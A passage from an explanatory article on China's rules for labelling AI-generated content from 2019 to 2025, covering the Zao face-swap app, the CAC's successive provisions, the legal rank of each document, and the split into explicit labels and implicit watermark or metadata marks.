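# China's rules for labelling AI-generated content, 2019 to 2025

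## Chinese internet regulation and the problem the labels address

In China, companies that offer AI tools to the public must mark the text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes those tools produce. Apps and websites where people share this content must check for the marks and warn viewers. Regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the national internet regulator, introduced these duties in stages between 2019 and 2025. The CAC published the first rules in November 2019, three months after a face-swapping app had shown a very large audience how easy it had become to make fake videos.

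The app, Zao, came out on Friday 30 August 2019 and reached the top of Apple's free download chart in China within 24 hours, according to Caixin's *‘Deepfake’ App That Puts Your Face in the Movies Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2019). A user uploaded one portrait, and within seconds the app put that face on an actor in a famous film scene. Face-swapping was not new, but MIT Technology Review took the speed and smoothness of the swap, and its need for only one photo, as a measure of how far media fakery had advanced.

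Within days, users objected to the app's user agreement, not to the clips being fake. The Los Angeles Times' *China's red-hot face-swapping app provokes privacy concern* (2019) reported that an early version gave Zao "free, irrevocable, permanent, transferable" rights to whatever users uploaded. The app's store rating fell to 1.9 out of five, and the developer rewrote the terms. WeChat, the country's largest messaging app, blocked links to Zao, citing security risks. The industry ministry then summoned Momo, the social networking company behind the app. China Daily's *Experts* (2019) listed the ministry's demands, which did not include labelling the clips as synthetic: lawful collection of user data, a review of the user agreements, security evaluation of new technologies, and measures against online fraud.

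A CAC official set out the worry about deception in *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), a set of answers to reporters about new rules for online audio and video. China had 759 million online video users by then. The official said that "deep forgery" (深度伪造, the Chinese term for deepfakes) was concentrating and magnifying the risks that online video already carried, and that people might use it to endanger national security, disturb public order and infringe the rights of others. The official did not mention Zao, but the South China Morning Post's *China issues new rules to clamp down on deepfake technologies* traced the first deepfake headlines in China to the app. The timing fits, but it does not prove that Zao caused the rules.

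Later cases look much more like what the official had feared. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes two. During the National Day holiday of 2024, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the chief executive of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views; in some, the voice swore at people. After the Shigatse earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble spread widely.

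### What a label can tell, and to whom

People who came across the earthquake picture needed to know that it was synthetic. A few words on an image can tell viewers this.

Platforms and authorities also want to know who made a piece of content and with which service. In March 2025, an internet user named Xu used an app's AI writing function to produce a false story that a celebrity had gambled away a fortune abroad, then posted it on several platforms. Four days later, as Geopolitechs recounts, the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security announced that its investigation had identified the person, the time and the tool. An "AI-generated" label would have warned readers, but it would not have led anyone to Xu or to the app. To make that possible, the story would have needed to carry some record of its origin, preferably machine-readable, since platforms handle far too many posts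 to trace each by hand.

CAC officials divide the matter slightly differently, into three questions: which content is synthetic, who generated it, and where it came from. They set these out in their commentary on the CAC's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, 2025; hereafter the 2025 Measures). Only the first question is of much use to someone scrolling through videos. The other two are both about origin.

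Chinese law has a separate kind of label for each purpose. Under Article 3 of the 2025 Measures, an explicit label is text, sound, graphics or a similar sign that users can plainly perceive, either in the content or on the interface around it. Examples are the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture and a spoken notice at the start of an audio clip. An implicit label is a mark that a company adds to the file's data by technical means and that users do not readily notice, such as an entry inside a downloaded picture with the name of the AI service that produced it. Users don't normally see the entry when they open the picture, but a platform's software can find it.

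An implicit label can be placed in a file's metadata or in the content itself as a digital watermark. File metadata is descriptive information in the file's header, in a set format, that records such things as the file's source, attributes and purpose. Phones write metadata into every photo, which lets gallery apps sort pictures by date. A digital watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels of a picture, the samples of a sound recording or the choice of words in a text. A generator might make thousands of pixels very slightly lighter or darker in a pattern that people don't notice but a detection program recognises. A screenshot creates a new file without the old file's metadata, but a watermark in the pixels may remain.

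In ordinary English, "watermark" also means the visible logo that many apps put on their videos. Under the Chinese scheme, a logo that tells viewers a video is synthetic is an explicit label, not a digital watermark.

### The regulators and the companies they regulate

The CAC is both a Party office and a state office, and its website bears the names of both, the office of the Communist Party's central commission for cybersecurity and informatisation and the state internet information office. It writes rules and keeps the official list of generative AI services. By 31 October 2026 companies had completed the filing procedure for 1,245 services, according to the CAC's periodic notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC's local branches had registered another 955 apps or functions that run on a model already on the list. These numbers give a rough idea of how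 many services the labelling rules have to cover.

Three other authorities share the supervision of labels:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecommunications and the internet industry. It was this ministry that summoned Momo over Zao.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, who investigate rumours and fraud.
- The National Radio and Television Administration covers broadcasting and online programmes.

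The CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the Deep Synthesis Provisions, set out the division of labour most clearly. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to generate or edit text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Under Article 3, the CAC coordinates nationwide, and the telecommunications and public security authorities supervise within their own fields. The broadcasting authority has recently been active in its field too. At a press conference on 17 September 2026, its officials said that programmes made with AI must carry a label, according to 李's report for the state broadcaster, *严禁AI魔改 广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加内容标识* (2026). Rules for micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes, had required a notice in every AI-made episode since 1 September, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

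The companies on the other side have two roles. A generation provider is an organisation or person that offers the public an AI service that generates or synthesises content. A platform, legally called a provider of online content dissemination services, is a service on which users publish and spread content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) names familiar examples of both. Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot are generation services. Douyin (the Chinese sister app of TikTok), Weibo, Bilibili and Xiaohongshu are platforms. In the Zao episode, Zao's developer was the generation provider, and WeChat, where users shared the clips, was a platform.

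A company's role depends on what each of its services does. Tencent has a generation provider's duties for its chatbot, Yuanbao, and a platform's duties for what people post on WeChat. The rules separate the two roles because a generation provider already knows that its output is synthetic, while a platform has to work out whether a user's upload was AI-generated.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

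The force of a labelling duty depends partly on the rank of the document that contains it. Laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, rank highest and are adopted by the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee. Administrative regulations, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issues, rank second, followed by departmental rules, which ministries and agencies under the State Council issue by formal order. Normative documents, which are official notices and the texts attached to them, rank lowest and spell out how people are to carry out duties.

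Three layers of the labelling system are departmental rules, each issued with a numbered order and the names of the heads of the agencies behind it. They are the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the Algorithm Provisions, which cover recommendation algorithms (Order No. 9); the Deep Synthesis Provisions (Order No. 12); and the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Generative AI Measures (Order No. 15).

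The 2025 Measures have no such order. The CAC and its partners sent them to local authorities with a notice, and the CAC calls them a normative document in its own commentary. The CAC's audio and video rules, *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019) (the 2019 Provisions), went out in the same numbered series of notices, so by their form they are also a normative document. The titles don't indicate rank, since "Provisions" and "Measures" both appear on documents of either rank.

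Rank matters most for punishment. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) settles which documents may create a penalty, and the powers shrink from one rank to the next:

- Laws may create any type of penalty, and only laws may create penalties that restrict personal freedom, such as detention.
- Administrative regulations may create the other types, including fines, confiscation and the closure of a business. Where a law already punishes the conduct, they may only add detail within the limits of that law.
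- Departmental rules may likewise add detail to penalties that already exist in a law or administrative regulation. Where neither covers the matter, they may create only a warning, a public notice of criticism or a limited fine.
- Normative documents may create no penalties at all. Article 16 reserves that power for laws, regulations and government rules.

Local legislatures and governments have similar, narrower powers, but the labelling system is national.

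The cap on fines that a departmental rule creates on its own is low for a large technology company. In a notice on applying the law, the State Council (2021) set it at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where the violation concerns life and health or financial safety and has done harm. A ministry needs the State Council's approval to exceed these limits. Under the same notice, penalty clauses in normative documents are void and officials may not rely on them.

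If a platform ignores a duty that appears only in the 2025 Measures, an official cannot fine it under the Measures alone. The official has to find a law, an administrative regulation or a departmental rule that already punishes the same conduct, and has to stay within its limits. Article 13 of the Measures therefore refers officials to those higher documents. This is one reason the older documents still matter, even though the Measures are newer and more detailed.

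Technical standards are separate from this hierarchy. National standards are either mandatory or voluntary (the Chinese term for voluntary is "recommended"), while industry and local standards can only be voluntary. The National Radio and Television Administration's *广播电视和网络视听标准化管理办法* restates this for its own field. Mandatory standards set technical details that companies must follow, such as the format of a label. The Labelling Standard, the last layer of the system, is mandatory, and the 2025 Measures separately require providers to comply with mandatory national standards. But a standard cannot create penalties, so it too relies on higher-ranking rules for its sanctions.

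### The layers by date

| Layer | Issuers | Rank | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Provisions | CAC; Ministry of Culture and Tourism; National Radio and Television Administration | Normative document (by its form) | 1 January 2020 |
| Algorithm Provisions | CAC; Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology; the market regulator (State Administration for Market Regulation) | Departmental rule | 1 March 2022 |
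| Deep Synthesis Provisions | CAC; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security | Departmental rule | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI Measures | CAC; National Development and Reform Commission; Ministries of Education, of Science and Technology, of Industry and Information Technology, and of Public Security; National Radio and Television Administration | Departmental rule | 15 August 2023 |
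| 2025 Measures | CAC; Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology; National Radio and Television Administration | Normative document | 1 September 2025 |
| Labelling Standard (GB 45438-2025) | State Administration for Market Regulation; Standardization Administration of China | Mandatory national standard | 1 September 2025 |

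## The first labelling duties, 2019 to 2022

Most of the 19 articles in the 2019 Provisions deal with the ordinary running of video and music sites, such as real-name registration, content review and complaint channels. Only Articles 10 to 13 deal with synthetic media. They bind every "provider", which means any organisation or person that lets the public make, publish or spread audio and video through a website or an app. This definition covers both Zao and Douyin. Separate duties for generation providers and platforms came later. People who use such services also have duties.

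### From launch to takedown

Under Article 10, a company must carry out a security assessment before it launches an audio or video service based on deep learning, virtual reality or other new technologies if the service has "media attributes" or a "social mobilisation function". Roughly, these are services that could spread news or get many people to act together. A company that adds or changes such a function in an existing service has the same duty. The Provisions do not define either term, and they refer to other state rules for the assessment.

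In March 2021, regulators summoned 11 companies, including Xiaomi and the short-video platform Kuaishou, over voice-chat and deepfake apps that had not undergone a security assessment, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens security assessment of voice software, apps involving 'deepfake' tech* (2021). Caixin's *Clubhouse Knockoffs, ‘Deepfakers’ Land on Cyber Regulator’s Radar* (2021) describes the campaign as covering apps with "properties of public opinion" and "capacity for social mobilization". Article 10 refers to "media attributes" rather than "properties of public opinion", so officials may have relied on other assessment rules as well.

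Under Article 11, providers and users who use these technologies to make, publish or spread "non-authentic" (非真实) audio or video must mark it conspicuously. Because the duty covers spreading as well as making, someone who reposts an unmarked face-swap has the same duty as the person who made it.

Article 11 also bans providers and users from using these technologies to make, publish or spread false news, even if it is marked. Anyone who reposts audio or video news, synthetic or real, may take it only from organisations the state has approved for the purpose.

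Article 12 deals with content that slips through. Providers must deploy technology that identifies two kinds of material: audio and video that break the law, and audio and video that are non-authentic. What a provider has to do next depends on which of these it finds:

- If a user has posted illegal content, the provider must stop transmitting it, remove it or take similar steps, keep records and report to the authorities.
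- If the content is merely unmarked, the provider must stop transmitting it at once, and may resume after someone has marked it conspicuously.

A provider can correct a missing label. If a platform's software detects an unmarked face-swap posted by a user, the platform takes the clip down, adds a notice that it is synthetic and puts it back up. It has no duty to report the user. The wording suggests that the platform should add the notice itself, but doesn't clearly rule out asking the user for a marked version.

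This hold-back rule applies only once the provider finds the unmarked clip, so it depends heavily on detection, which was immature. In early 2019 the CAC had asked an industry alliance to set up a technical advisory committee on AI and online content. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), the committee began collecting descriptions of deepfake and detection software from companies in January 2020. The duty to deploy detection took effect that same month.

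An AI researcher in Europe told TechNode in *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019) that detection "will always be an arms race". The researcher also said that systematically labelling synthetic content would give developers a good collection of examples for training detectors, a benefit the Chinese rules do not mention.

Article 13 also requires providers to publish a correction or take similar measures, and to file the details with the authorities, if users spread rumours using techniques for generating false images, audio or video.

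Providers have to write these duties into their service agreements with users. They can warn users who break the agreement, restrict their functions, suspend their updates or close their accounts. Reuters' *China announces new rules for online video and audio content* (2019) reported that failure to follow the rules "could be considered a criminal offence". However, Article 18 refers officials to existing laws, including criminal law where the conduct is already a crime, and does not make leaving out a label an offence.

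### The regulator's reasons

A CAC official told reporters that China urgently needed rules for this field. The official cited 608 million online music users in addition to the video audience. The rules were to make clear that providers and the companies that supply them with technology were responsible for what people see and hear.

The harms the official listed all come from illegal uses. The official did not mention a more modest reason for labels, that viewers may want to know how a clip was made. The labelling duty and the ban on false news share one item in a list of four requirements, and the official's answers omit the rule on holding back unmarked clips. Labelling seems to have been a small part of a policy on harmful content.

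The policy also came before deepfakes had become a serious problem in China. Jing Dong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said at the time that China was "not facing any serious problems with deepfakes", but warned that the technology was getting easier to use and the fakes were improving. An employee of a video-streaming company told TechNode that scammers were already taking fans' money without deepfakes, by setting up fake celebrity profiles or copies of paid streaming sites.

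Sheehan considers the 2019 Provisions "likely a slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao, and notes that journalists had asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating the app. This makes the link more plausible than the timing alone does. But the rules also fit a longer sequence of events. In February 2019, a user put the actress Yang Mi's face on another actress in an old television series, and the clip went viral. Two months later, a legislative subcommittee announced changes to the draft civil code that would ban the use of digital fabrication to violate someone's rights in their own likeness. Those changes protected the people depicted, and the 2019 Provisions added a protection for viewers.

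### What counts as "non-authentic"

Neither the Provisions nor the official's answers explain "non-authentic", and English accounts of the duty vary widely. Sheehan translates the phrase as "false audiovisual information", while China Justice Observer's *Administrative Regulations on Online Audio and Video Information Services* uses "unreal audio and video information". Xinhua (2019) referred to "digitally-altered" content. Reuters reported that people would have to mark "any use of AI or virtual reality", and the South China Morning Post likewise understood the duty to cover any content involving the new technologies.

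These differences amount to three possible rules, which lead to different results for ordinary clips. The table applies each rule to five examples, all made or edited with deep learning.

| Clip | If only deceptive content counts | If all synthetic or altered content counts | If any use of the technology counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice passed off as a real person's words | Label | Label | Label |
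| A friend's face in a famous film scene, shared as a joke | Probably no label | Label | Label |
| A generated dragon in a fantasy series | No label | Label | Label |
| A real holiday video with a filter that lengthens people's legs | Debatable | Label | Label |
| A real interview with the background noise removed | No label | Debatable | Label |

The wording of the Provisions fits the middle column best. Article 11 requires people to mark "non-authentic" (非真实) content and bans them from making "false" (虚假) news. If the drafters had meant "false" both times, they would probably have used the same word. Article 12 also requires software that recognises non-authentic audio and video. Software can detect traces of synthesis, but it can hardly determine whether a clip will deceive anyone, since that depends on the caption, the audience and what people already know.

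Reuters and the South China Morning Post probably read the duty too widely. If every use of deep learning needed a mark, the word "non-authentic" would add nothing to the sentence. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the drafters were not consistent. Article 13 uses 虚假 to describe techniques for generating images and sound, where it seems to mean little more than "artificial".

As worded, the duty probably covers a plainly fictional film effect such as the dragon, at least when the series is on a streaming site. The Provisions have no exception for fiction, satire or effects that nobody could mistake for real. The argument against covering the dragon is that it falls outside the duty's purpose, since nobody believes in it, it violates nobody's rights, and it presents none of the dangers the official described. It is hard to imagine a regulator pursuing the producers, but they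 would be relying on the regulator's good sense rather than on the wording of the rule.

The labelling duty also depends on the tool used. Article 11 covers only deep learning, virtual reality and similar new technologies, so the same dragon drawn with ordinary graphics software would probably not need a label. A misleading clip made by cutting and slowing down real footage would probably not need one either, however many people it misled.

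The scope was vague, "perhaps intentionally so", according to Sheehan. A vague rule lets a regulator cover next year's apps without rewriting it. But it burdens companies, because a cautious one would have to label every beauty filter. The South China Morning Post pointed out that phone users could already lengthen their legs or change their eye colour in photos and videos.

### No text, no pictures, no format

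The labelling duty covers only audio and video. The official did not say why, but the most likely reason is that the drafters were writing rules for audio and video services and included synthetic media as one topic. The culture ministry and the broadcasting authority were two of the three issuing bodies, and the older rules that the Provisions build on cover online audiovisual programmes, among other things. Face-swapped video was also drawing public attention in 2019.

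Still images appear in Article 13, on rumours, but not in Article 11, on labels. If the false picture of a child under earthquake rubble had circulated in 2020, a video platform might have had to correct the rumour, but the Provisions would not have required the person who posted the picture to label it as synthetic. A machine-written false story would not have needed a label either.

Even for video, the Provisions require only that a label be conspicuous. They do not specify its size, position, duration or wording. A company could put a notice across the picture for the whole clip, show one for two seconds at the start, or write a line under the video on its own page. That line would be lost as soon as a viewer downloaded the clip and posted it elsewhere. The Provisions also do not require a mark that software can read, so one platform had no dependable way of recognising another's labels.

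TechNode expected detailed standards to follow, and the Provisions encourage industry bodies to write some. The mandatory standard on label format would have clarified the duty, but it took effect only in September 2025, more than five years after the duty did.

### Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions

The next rules on online content, the CAC's Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, took effect in March 2020. They barred people and companies from using deep learning or virtual reality for activities that the law already prohibited, but did not add a labelling duty.

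A wider labelling duty came with the Algorithm Provisions, which mainly regulate recommendation algorithms. Sheehan traces them to a conflict over Toutiao, a news app that chose stories to suit each reader's interests, while the Communist Party wanted to decide which news people saw first. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the internet matters that needed legislation. The CAC published a draft of the provisions in August 2021, and four agencies signed the final version on 31 December.

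Article 2 of the Algorithm Provisions lists five types of algorithm: generation and synthesis, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and dispatch and decision-making (which assigns orders to delivery drivers, for example). A company that only generates pictures for its users is therefore legally a provider of "algorithmic recommendation services", even though most people would not call that recommending. If its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it has to file details of its algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment.

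The first paragraph of Article 9 requires a provider that finds algorithmically generated or synthesised information without a conspicuous mark to mark it conspicuously before continuing to transmit it. The English translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) has only "marked with an indicator", omitting the word "conspicuous" (显著), which appears twice in the Chinese sentence. Without that word, a hidden mark in the file would seem to be enough.

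Article 9 widens the hold-back rule of 2019. It covers "information" of any kind, including text and still images. It also drops the word "non-authentic", so a provider only has to ask whether an algorithm generated or synthesised the content, not whether the content is real. A generated clip of a dragon is covered, and so is an accurate weather report written by a program. Some cases remain difficult because Article 9 doesn't specify how much editing turns a real photograph into a synthesised one.

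The duty also covers more companies. The 2019 Provisions already applied to those who spread synthetic clips, but only on audio and video services. Article 9 applies to news feeds, search engines, online shops and any other service that uses one of the five types of algorithm, regardless of who made the content. It formally binds generation providers too, but its wording about "finding" unmarked content and "continuing" to transmit it is clearly suited to services that carry other people's material.

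Users have no labelling duty under the Algorithm Provisions. From March 2022, a person still had to mark a synthetic video they posted under the 2019 Provisions, but neither document required them to mark a synthetic picture. A platform that noticed the picture had to add the mark.

Article 9 requires providers to build a database of features for recognising illegal and undesirable information, but not synthetic information. The duty to deploy software to detect synthetic content still covered only audio and video. A platform that never looked for unmarked synthetic text or pictures would not find any, and so would never have to label them. The 2025 Measures addressed this by specifying what platforms must check in each upload.

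Article 13 also bans synthetic news. DigiChina notes that this ban was not in the August draft and that it parallels Article 11 of the 2019 Provisions. The new ban extends to written news, but it applies only to companies that provide online news services, while the 2019 ban also applies to ordinary users.

The Algorithm Provisions, a departmental rule, add a modest penalty for breaching the labelling rule. If no higher-ranking document already covers the breach, officials may give a warning or a public notice of criticism and order the company to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. No earlier document in the labelling system set a fine for leaving synthetic content unmarked.

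The CAC's 2025 Measures cite the Algorithm Provisions among their legal bases, but not the 2019 Provisions. Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions was no more specific than the 2019 Provisions about what a label should look like, and it was the newest labelling rule for only ten months. Sheehan dates the first draft of the Deep Synthesis Provisions to 28 January 2022, a month before Article 9 took effect.

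## The deep synthesis rules and the split into two kinds of label

The only labelling rule in the 2019 Provisions and the Algorithm Provisions is that synthetic content must be marked conspicuously. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require a company whose service generates or edits content to put a technical mark on all its output, and to add a conspicuous label if the output might mislead people. The implicit label and the explicit label both began with these requirements, although the text uses neither term.

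The Provisions also moved labelling earlier, from the platform that finds synthetic content to the provider whose service generated it.

The CAC explained its reasons in a note to the January 2022 draft, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reproduces in Chinese. Earlier documents had set requirements for synthetic media, and the CAC now wanted to spell out the situations in which people use the technology. It also mentioned that people had used the technology to damage reputations and commit fraud by impersonating others.

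### Article 16: a technical mark on everything

Article 16 requires providers to use technical measures to add a mark that does not affect use of the content, and to keep logs as other laws and state rules require. The duty covers everything people generate or edit with the service, with no exception for harmless content or small edits. Article 23 counts image enhancement and repair as deep synthesis, so a website that sharpens old family photos with deep learning must mark the results, just as a face-swapping app must.

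Article 16 doesn't require the mark to be hidden. It calls the mark 标识, the same word Article 17 uses for the conspicuous label. English readers can easily miss this because the translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) has "symbols" in Article 16 and "label" in Article 17. A tiny logo in the corner of a picture might satisfy Article 16, since people can still use the picture. But the words "technical measures" and the pairing of the mark with logs suggest that it is meant for software. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis of how the system works in practice, also treats Article 16 as the source of implicit labels.

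Such a mark would be useful to an investigator because of the logs. If a picture carries the name of a service and a number for that item, the provider can look up the number in its logs and find the account that requested the picture. Article 9 of the same Provisions requires the provider to verify users' identities, for example by phone number or identity card number, before it lets them publish anything, so the account can be traced to a person.

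This chain works only if the mark contains enough information, and Article 16 does not specify what the mark must contain. A provider that wrote only "AI" into the file could argue that it had complied, though nobody could trace the picture from that mark.

### Article 17: a conspicuous label where the public might be misled

Article 17 lists five groups of services. If a listed service might confuse or mislead the public about what they are seeing or hearing, the provider must put a conspicuous label in a reasonable position in the content. The examples in the table are illustrative, because the Provisions give none.

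| Service listed in Article 17 | Example |
|---|---|
| Generating or editing text in a way that simulates a natural person, such as smart dialogue and smart writing | A customer-service chatbot that answers like a human employee |
| Generating speech, such as synthetic or imitated voices, or editing it so that a person's identifying features change significantly | The cloned voice of Lei Jun |
| Generating images or video of people, swapping or manipulating faces, manipulating posture, or editing that significantly changes identifying features | A Zao clip with the user's face on a film actor |
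| Generating or editing immersive, realistic scenes that people can experience or interact with | A lifelike street that people walk through in a virtual reality headset |
| Other services that generate content or significantly change it | A generated news-style photo of a collapsed bridge |

Providers of all other deep synthesis services only have to offer a function for adding a conspicuous label and tell users that they may use it.

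This gives plainly fictional content the exception that the 2019 Provisions lacked. The company whose generator produced the dragon for a fantasy series probably doesn't have to label it conspicuously, but it must still add the technical mark that Article 16 requires. Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions also covers the dragon, however, so a video platform that finds it unlabelled has to add a conspicuous mark. The CAC issued both rules within a year of each other, and neither includes an explanation of how to apply them together.

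"Confuse or mistake" is the vaguest part of the article, and OCPL notes that the rules never clearly define it. It is also unclear whether a provider has to assess its service as a whole or each piece of content. In the Chinese sentence, the condition follows the words "provides the following deep synthesis services", so a provider could ask whether a face-swapping app is the sort of service that confuses people and, if so, label everything it produces. OCPL describes the duty as applying to *content* that may confuse the public, which would mean judging each clip separately. A provider can hardly do that well, because it has far too many clips to look at and can't know what caption a user will add later.

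The safe course for a company is to label everything. The search company Baidu already watermarked all images from its generator Wenxin Yige when the CAC was drafting its rules on generative AI in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Regulations*. The reason may not have been caution about Article 17, since a watermark also advertises the product, as OCPL points out.

It is also unclear which services fall outside the list, because the last group in the table covers any service that generates content, which seems to leave almost nothing over. A commentary published by Conventus Law, a legal publisher, suggests that the remaining services are probably those that produce non-human voices and images or video without faces. The CAC's note to the draft instead required conspicuous labels on content that a service had generated or significantly changed, and left only "other" content to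 the user's choice. On that view, the remaining services are those that do light editing, such as removing background noise.

The CAC's position fits the wording of the list better. The photo of the collapsed bridge shows no face, but it is generated and could frighten a whole city. The commentary is more convincing for pictures that could not mislead anyone, because the final text, unlike the draft, requires the label only where content might confuse people.

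### Article 18: no removing the labels

Article 18 prohibits any organisation or individual from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal the labels required by Articles 16 and 17. It is the only one of the three articles that binds ordinary users. The earlier rules required people to add marks but did not prohibit removing them.

A website that erases "AI-generated" from videos for a fee clearly breaks Article 18, as does a person who paints over the words with editing software. A screenshot is harder to judge, because it doesn't copy the file's metadata, even if the person only wanted a quick copy, and Article 18 does not mention intent. By contrast, the draft of the 2025 Measures banned only "maliciously" deleting or concealing labels, according to TechNode's *China drafts national law on labeling AI-generated content* (2024).

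The ban also carries few penalties for users. Article 22 refers officials to existing laws and regulations for punishing providers and the companies that supply them with technology, but that provision does not mention users. A person who removes a label faces punishment only if the act also breaches public security law or is a crime.

### How the draft differed

The January 2022 draft already included both kinds of label, in Articles 13 and 14. The final text has several changes, most of which gave providers more flexibility.

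| Point | January 2022 draft | Final Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical mark | In the content itself, so that the provider could identify and trace it | No stated location or purpose |
| When a listed service needs a conspicuous label | Always | If it may confuse or mislead the public |
| Position of the label | Set separately for each medium | "Reasonable" position or area |
| Unlabelled content that a provider discovers | Stop spreading it until it has a label | No rule |
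| Removing labels | No rule | Banned |
| Who must label | Service providers, including suppliers of the technology | Service providers only |

The condition about confusion matters most because it gives the two marks quite different scopes. The draft would have required providers to put a conspicuous label on everything from a listed service, and the technical mark would have covered the same content plus light edits. In the final text, the technical mark still applies to everything, but the conspicuous label is required only where there is a risk of confusion.

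The draft was more specific about where labels should go. A written article needed its label near the note on its source, an audio clip needed a spoken notice or something similar, and a picture or video needed a label in an obvious place. The wording "reasonable position" gives app designers more freedom but leaves them unsure whether their choice is good enough. The 2025 rules went back to setting positions for each medium.

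The final text dropped two parts of the draft's rule on the technical mark. The draft required a mark "in the information content" (在信息内容中), which suggests a digital watermark. Without those words, a provider can more easily argue that an entry in the file's metadata is sufficient. The final text also omits the mark's purpose, which was to let the provider identify and trace content after publication. This aim was modest, since a company had to recognise only its own output, but without it the rule has no test that a mark could pass or fail.

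Draft Article 15, on unlabelled content, may have been dropped because it largely repeated Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions. The draft also set a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaches of the labelling articles that no law or administrative regulation covered. The final Provisions set no fine of their own, although, as a departmental rule, they could have.

The list of examples of deep synthesis also changed as the technology advanced. The draft listed image enhancement and repair, but the only image generation it mentioned was of faces. The final version added the generation of whole images, after image generators such as Stable Diffusion had reached the general public in the intervening months. Neither list was exhaustive, so the draft probably covered generated landscapes too. The heads of the three agencies signed the final text on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released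 ChatGPT.

### Article 12 of the Generative AI Measures

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the Generative AI Measures took effect that August. The Measures add very little on labels. Article 12 requires providers to label "images, videos, and other generated content" (CYRILLA's translation) in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but it does not define a label or specify a format.

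The wording of the labelling article hardly changed during drafting, though it moved from number 16 to number 12. The regulators rewrote much of the text around it. The CAC's April draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, and would have given companies three months to retrain a model so that it did not repeat an unlawful answer. Both requirements disappeared or became much softer.

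Article 12 names images and video but not text, which is odd because chatbots were the main reason for the new rules and Article 2 lists text first among the outputs of generative AI services. One could argue from this that the drafters left text out on purpose. "Other generated content" would then mean things similar to images and video, such as audio.

Article 12 is better read as including text, because "other generated content" is broad and the Provisions it refers to cover text explicitly. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is also a deep synthesis provider, so Articles 16 and 17 would require it to label text even without Article 12.

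A chatbot company still faces practical questions that neither document answers. Suppose someone asks Doubao for a restaurant review and posts it on Xiaohongshu. The person who requested the review knows that a machine wrote it, but later readers may be confused and take it for a customer's opinion. Doubao needs no conspicuous label on this answer if only the chat counts, but almost any fluent text needs one if later readers count as "the public".

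Next, the company has to decide where to put the label. Article 17 requires a label in the generated content, which for a chatbot would mean a line in every answer. A permanent notice at the bottom of the chat window is much less annoying, but it isn't copied with the answer. A line inside the answer would be copied, though the user could then delete it. It is unclear whether deleting it by hand would count as using "technical means" under Article 18.

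The technical mark is even harder to add. An answer in a chat window isn't a downloaded file, so it has no metadata to hold the mark. A provider could hide a signal in the choice of words, but a two-line answer leaves little room for one. Article 16 still applies to text without exception.

The April draft listed computer code among the outputs of generative AI, but the final Article 2 does not mention it. The article still covers text "and other content", so code is probably included, though it is unclear why code would need a conspicuous label.

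Article 12 also affects who has to label. Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a company that only supplies the model behind another company's app is a technical supporter and has no labelling duty. But the Generative AI Measures count anyone who offers generative AI through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model, as a provider. The same supplier may therefore have to label. Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI-Generated Content* (2023), a data law blog post, said it was uncertain how officials would enforce the requirements against the different companies involved.

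### The practice guide of August 2023

The National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, issued the first official figures. It published a draft guide to labelling on 8 August 2023, closed the consultation on 11 August and adopted the final version on 25 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). The Generative AI Measures had taken effect ten days earlier.

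The guide is one of a series of practice guides from the committee's secretariat, not a standard. The preface to a 2026 draft in the same series describes these guides as technical documents related to standards, meant to spread knowledge and offer guidance on practice. OCPL calls a later practice guide on labelling "non-binding". Companies had no legal duty to follow the guide, so using a smaller label than it recommended did not by itself break any rule. But officials deciding whether a label was "conspicuous" had no other official figures to consult, so the guide probably carried some weight.

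It introduced the words "explicit" and "implicit", though not quite in their present sense. The guide describes four kinds of mark:

- A notice text, such as "Generated by AI", which stays on screen near the place where the service shows its output or the user types. Pictures and videos carry the notice in the image.
- An explicit watermark, which is semi-transparent text spread evenly across the background of the interface. Providers can use it there instead of the notice text. Inside Privacy gives 90% transparency as an example of a setting that people can see without finding it intrusive.
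- An implicit watermark, which is a digital watermark in an image, video or audio clip.
- An entry in the metadata of content that the service saves as a file.

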